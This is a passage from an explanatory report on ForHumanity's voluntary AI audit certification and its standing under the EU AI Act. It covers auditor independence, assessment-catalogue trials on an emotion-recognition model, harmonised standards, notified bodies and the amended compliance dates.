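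ForHumanity also forbids advisers and auditors to send each other clients "excessively", but it doesn't say how many referrals are too many. This rule is surprisingly vague for an organisation that promises binary criteria. The auditors' code has clearer rules about money, prohibiting referral fees and audit fees that depend on a favourable opinion. Auditors must also report shareholdings, loans and other financial ties to a client.

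*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that impartiality is only part of independence. Its audit protocol also grades the evidence and checks whether auditor and client share the same technical "substrate". ISO/IEC 42006 covers only impartiality, and ForHumanity's independence rules likewise concern business and personal ties. An audit firm could meet both sets of requirements and still check the CV-ranking tool with software that uses the same language model and might miss the same problems.

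ForHumanity writes the criteria, examines the auditors, selects audit files for inspection and hears appeals against the criteria. Licensees owe it fees when their clients pay them, so it has a financial reason to keep licensees in business even though it's also supposed to discipline them. In US financial audit, separate bodies write the accounting rules, license accountants and inspect the auditors of listed companies.

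ForHumanity has several safeguards:

- As a public charity, it has no shareholders who could take a profit. It still needs income, and can want to grow.
- All licensees of the same kind get identical, non-negotiable terms. This makes it harder to favour a large audit firm, but does not reduce ForHumanity's interest in the total number of audits.
- The Ethics Committee that investigates auditors has at least five members and excludes the executive director. Sanctions are public and range from a warning to a permanent ban.
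- National accreditation bodies oversee the certification bodies, and governments can review the criteria.

The Ethics Committee is less separate than it looks, because auditors who lose their status may be able to appeal to the executive director. Outside accreditation is the strongest safeguard because it doesn't depend on ForHumanity policing itself, but the manual requires it only "as applicable". Before relying on a certificate, a buyer should check whether an accreditation body has assessed the audit firm for this scheme.

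### What is known from practice

ForHumanity's certifications page lists qualifications for individuals and names no organisation that has passed an audit. No company certified under the EU AI Act scheme has turned up elsewhere either, though companies may have kept audits confidential. BABL AI's work in New York shows that certified auditors audit hiring tools, but under a different law and different criteria. Without a public EU case, it is hard to estimate what an audit costs, how long it takes or how many companies fail.

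Two trials of an AI assessment catalogue unconnected to ForHumanity's scheme give some idea of the practical problems. The German research organisation Fraunhofer publishes the catalogue, and assessors using it work through a long questionnaire on six subjects, including fairness and reliability. Neither trial tested ForHumanity's criteria.

In *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) applied the scheme to an art installation that reads viewers' facial expressions and changes the plot of a film in response. They assessed only fairness and reliability. They judged that the system could be certified for reliability if its testing and documentation were improved. It failed on fairness because its developers had not defined target groups or fairness measures. The researchers found the catalogue thorough but slow to use, with some nearly redundant questions.

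They had chosen this system partly because it was open-source and seemed well documented. In a longer account of the trial, *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) report that the original developers answered some questions. But the system was no longer maintained, so nobody could fix the problems found in the assessment. The provider of an old CV-ranking tool could have the same problem if its engineers have left.

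For the second trial, the researchers rebuilt the emotion-recognition model, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, report these results:

| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (uncertainty) | 1.38 | 0.53 |

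The model had four emotions to choose from, so its 27% confidence was barely above the 25% of an even split, which has the maximum entropy of about 1.39. The documented accuracy did not reveal this problem, and the researchers found it only by testing the model. This is a good reason for ForHumanity's auditors to use their power to replace a document check with a technical test.

The improvement is harder to measure than it looks from the table, because the researchers changed the data as well as the model, and the two accuracy figures come from different test images. Higher confidence is also not always better. If 78.7% is the average confidence over all predictions, the improved model is overconfident, because it is right only 68.2% of the time.

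The improved model passed on both subjects, even though its accuracy for people aged 70 and over was only 45.6%. The researchers accepted this because they could not find more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. They had built the system, improved it and judged the result themselves, a combination that ForHumanity's independence rules prohibit. An outside auditor might have questioned the exception for older people.

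## What a ForHumanity certificate counts for under EU law

A ForHumanity certificate cannot replace the conformity assessment of any high-risk system. The Act has no procedure for approving private audit criteria, and a company that passes the audit keeps all its legal duties. The audit can still supply evidence for the required assessment, but the usefulness of that evidence depends mostly on who carries out the assessment.

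| System | Who assesses conformity | What the certificate can do |
|---|---|---|
| CV-ranking tool | The provider | Support the provider's own assessment |
| Face recognition software | A notified body, unless the provider qualifies for internal control | Help the provider prepare |
| Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device | Usually a notified body under medical device law | Accompany the assessment |
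| System outside the high-risk class | Nobody | Serve as a voluntary check |

### The certificate in three cases

The certificate is most useful to the provider of a CV-ranking tool, who assesses their own product under internal control. ForHumanity's auditors ask for much of the material that the provider has to check anyway. If a national authority later demands proof, the provider can hand over the audit report and its supporting documents. The authority doesn't have to agree with the auditors' findings, and it can reject a fairness threshold that the auditors had to accept.

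Providers of software that recognises faces at a distance can use internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, and ForHumanity's criteria are neither. If the high-risk duties applied today, such a provider would almost certainly need a notified body, because the first AI standard with legal effect covers quality management and not the requirements for the system itself. The notified body could read a ForHumanity report, but it would still have to examine the technical documentation and reach its own decision.

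A ForHumanity auditor has no role in the medical device procedure that diagnostic software goes through. The manufacturer may build the Act's quality management duties into the system that medical device law already requires, so a separate set of ForHumanity policies could duplicate work. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify where parts of the Act need not apply because product law protects people equally well. An earlier certificate could then cover duties that the manufacturer no longer has.

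### What gives a presumption of conformity

A presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof. The European Commission explains that public authorities then have to disprove conformity. The Act grants a presumption, or something close to it, on five grounds:

| Ground | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal | The requirements that the standard covers | European standards bodies write it, and the Commission reviews and cites it |
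| Common specification | The requirements that the specification covers | The Commission adopts it when standards are missing or inadequate |
| Certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme | Cybersecurity under Article 15, as far as the certificate covers it | Regulation (EU) 2019/881 |
| Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, under certain conditions | Cybersecurity under Article 15 | Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 |
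| Training and testing on data that reflect the setting of use | Article 10(4), on data suited to that setting | The data themselves |

ForHumanity's criteria do not qualify under any of these. The third covers only official EU schemes whose references appear in the Official Journal, so ForHumanity's own EU cybersecurity scheme doesn't count.

An audit can still help with the last ground. Suppose a provider sells French hospitals a CV-ranking tool that it trained and tested on applications to such hospitals. ForHumanity's auditors examine where the data come from and whom they represent, so their report could document that the data match the setting where the tool is used. The presumption would follow from the data, so the provider would have it even without a certificate.

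In theory, the Commission could borrow from ForHumanity's criteria when it writes common specifications. Article 41 allows it to adopt such specifications only if it has asked for a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered an inadequate one. It must also have no expectation that a suitable standard will be cited within a reasonable period. Any borrowed text would get its legal force from the Commission's act, which the Commission would have to repeal once it cited a standard on the same requirements.

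A provider that does not follow a common specification must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. ForHumanity's evidence could help show this, but the provider would still have to make the comparison itself.

### The standards as of December 2026

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards bodies, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data, human oversight and quality management. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them.

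The first result is EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems for providers of AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it was adopted on 12 July and took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The standard on risk management, prEN 18228, reached the draft stage in May 2026. A provider that follows a draft standard gets no presumption of conformity from it.

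The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If citing the other standards takes as long, CEN and CENELEC will have to adopt them by early September 2027 for providers of CV-ranking tools to benefit from them when their duties begin.

The legal effect of EN 18286 is not entirely clear, despite its citation. Article 40(1) applies the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15), but quality management is in Article 17, which belongs to Section 3. The amended Article 40(2), in the text that Osborne Clarke published, refers to a presumption for Sections 2 and 3 together. Authorities will probably treat EN 18286 as giving a presumption of conformity with Article 17, but the Act's wording leaves room for dispute.

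ForHumanity's criteria on quality management overlap with EN 18286, but an auditor who marks them all as met has not checked compliance with the standard. The Commission found that even the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, a well-known international standard on AI management systems, do not match the quality management that the Act requires, so it asked for a new European standard. A cited standard comes with an annex that links its clauses to the Act. A company preparing to meet both the standard and ForHumanity's criteria could use that annex to find which clauses the criteria leave out.

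### ForHumanity's part in the standards committee

A training page for ForHumanity's scheme says that ForHumanity developed the criteria with JTC 21. ForHumanity doesn't mention the committee in its own account of its work on the Act. That work started before CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, so it cannot have begun as a joint project. Experts join the committee through their national standards bodies. Some of ForHumanity's many volunteers may well have done so, but that would be a much weaker connection than joint development.

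Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked for the technical committees' minutes and working documents to be made public. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). ForHumanity can fairly advertise its own drafting as open. But even proof that it cooperates closely with JTC 21 would not give its criteria legal effect, because only the Commission's citation of a finished standard does that.

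### The GDPR has an approval route

Under Article 42 of the GDPR, a private organisation can write certification criteria and submit them to a national data protection authority for approval. The AI Act has no equivalent procedure. The authority can approve the criteria for its own country, or the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, can approve them for the whole EU. The Board approved the first EU-wide seal, Europrivacy, in October 2022. Certificates last up to three years, and only an accredited certification body or a data protection authority may issue them.

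A company can use an approved certificate to help show that it complies with the GDPR, and an authority must take the certificate into account when deciding on a fine. The certificate does not reduce the company's responsibility. It covers the processing of personal data, not the safety or accuracy of an AI system.

Carrier told Pondering AI that ForHumanity had submitted a GDPR scheme to the European authorities and was awaiting approval for what would be the first such scheme for AI, adding "assuming we can get it done". He gave the interview when the high-risk duties were still due to start in August 2026, so the scheme's status may have changed. A submission has no legal effect, and anyone offered a ForHumanity GDPR certificate can check whether the scheme is in the Board's public register.

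If the authorities approve it, ForHumanity will have a certificate that EU law recognises, but its AI Act certificate will not have that status. A company that holds both should distinguish between them in its marketing.

### What a notified body must be

A ForHumanity licence does not make a certification body a notified body. To become one, a firm applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it is established. It describes the assessments it wants to carry out and proves its competence, with an accreditation certificate if it has one. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. The firm may start work as a notified body if none of them objects within two weeks, or within two months if it has no accreditation certificate.

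Designation covers only particular types of system, which Annex XIV has listed by code since the 2026 amendment. A firm that wants to assess face recognition software would need AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and probably AIH 0204, for machine learning on images and video. The list has no code for recruitment tools, because the Act doesn't let a notified body assess them.

The Act also requires a notified body to be independent of the provider and its competitors, to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability, and to always have enough technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI. A firm from outside the EU can qualify only if its country has an agreement with the EU, so a US audit firm would normally need to qualify through a European company.

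The Act's rule on consultancy looks stricter than ForHumanity's, which covers only work for the same client. Article 31(5) bars a notified body from direct involvement in the design or development of high-risk AI systems, without limiting the ban to systems it assesses. A consultancy that helps one company build a recruitment tool and audits another company's tool could meet ForHumanity's rule but be ineligible for designation as a notified body.

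ForHumanity's auditors could work for a notified body as subcontractors. They would have to follow the same rules as the notified body, the provider would have to agree, and the notified body would remain fully responsible. A notified body could also use ForHumanity's criteria as an internal checklist, as long as it based its decision on the Act. ForHumanity does not name any notified body that uses its scheme.

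The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of designated bodies and what each may assess, and a provider should check it before signing a contract. Parliament and Council gave delays in setting up national assessment frameworks as one reason for amending the Act, so few bodies may be available at first. Notified bodies under product laws, such as the one on medical devices, may already assess AI under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for medical devices begin. A manufacturer should ask whether its current assessor intends to apply.

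### Certificate periods and the Act's calendar

A notified body's certificate can last much longer than ForHumanity's, which is valid for 12 months. The European Commission's *Article 44* gives a maximum of five years for systems under Annex I and four for those under Annex III, renewable after a reassessment. Over four years, a company would need four ForHumanity audits. Annual audits are more likely to catch a system that has changed, although notified bodies also make periodic checks. A CV-ranking tool goes through internal control, which involves no certificate, so ForHumanity's annual audit would be its only regular outside check.

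The value of a 12-month certificate also depends on when the duties begin. Those dates have changed, and the new ones are in the official text on EUR-Lex.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 December 2027 | New start for Annex III systems |
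| 2 August 2028 | New start for Annex I systems, originally August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The amendment took effect six days before the original deadline. Parliament and the Council justified the delay on the grounds that standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and that complying without them would cost companies more.

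A ForHumanity certificate that a provider obtained in July 2026, in time for the original deadline, will expire in July 2027, almost five months before the provider's duties begin. The postponement has therefore weakened the case for certifying early. It also gives ForHumanity time to update its criteria to match the amended Act. Auditors should check that their version of the criteria dates from after July 2026.

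The rule for older systems may create another kind of demand for voluntary audits. A recruitment tool already on the market before 2 December 2027 falls under the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. Selling or installing one unit before then exempts the whole model, so providers have a reason to launch early and leave the design alone. If an employer buys such a tool in 2028, it may lawfully lack a declaration of conformity, and a voluntary audit could then be the only independent evidence about it. Tools for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

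### Whether voluntary certification is worth it

Carrier's main commercial argument is that buyers have begun to ask how a supplier controls bias, protects personal data and explains its model, so companies seek assurance before the law requires it. He gives no figures, and ForHumanity would benefit from this demand. But the argument is plausible for recruitment tools, because a large employer cannot easily inspect a supplier's model but can ask for an audit report.

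Public employers have a further reason to ask for a certificate. Article 27 requires them to assess how most Annex III systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. In similar cases, they may rely on an assessment the provider has already made. A city that buys a CV-ranking tool could build on the provider's Ethical Risk Assessment, and would have more reason to trust it if an outsider had checked the process that produced it.

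Certification can also help a provider find problems before it signs a declaration of conformity. For example, if an auditor finds in early 2027 that nobody recorded where the training data came from, the provider has time to fix the problem. A company could get much of this benefit from a consultant or an internal review, but without the pressure of an independent check, which Carrier values.

The first argument against certification is cost, since ForHumanity's audits recur every year and the company may need several certificates for one tool. The burden is heaviest for small firms. The Act lets them use a simplified form for technical documentation, and lets independent ones meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way. ForHumanity expects two expert committees, or an officer who formally takes over their duties, so a start-up could need more governance for a voluntary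 certificate than for the law.

Buyers may also mistake the certificate for proof of legal conformity, and ForHumanity's own description of the scheme makes this more likely. It would be more accurate to say that an auditor has checked the company against ForHumanity's reading of the Act. Once the duties apply, an employer should first ask for the declaration of conformity and the entry in the EU database, and treat the certificate as an extra.

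If the provider of a CV-ranking tool has a limited budget, it should start with EN 18286 and the file for its own assessment, because the law requires the assessment and gives the standard a recognised role. If customers then ask for outside assurance, autumn 2027 would be a sensible time for a ForHumanity audit, because more of the standards may be final by then and the certificate would cover most of the first year in which the duties apply.
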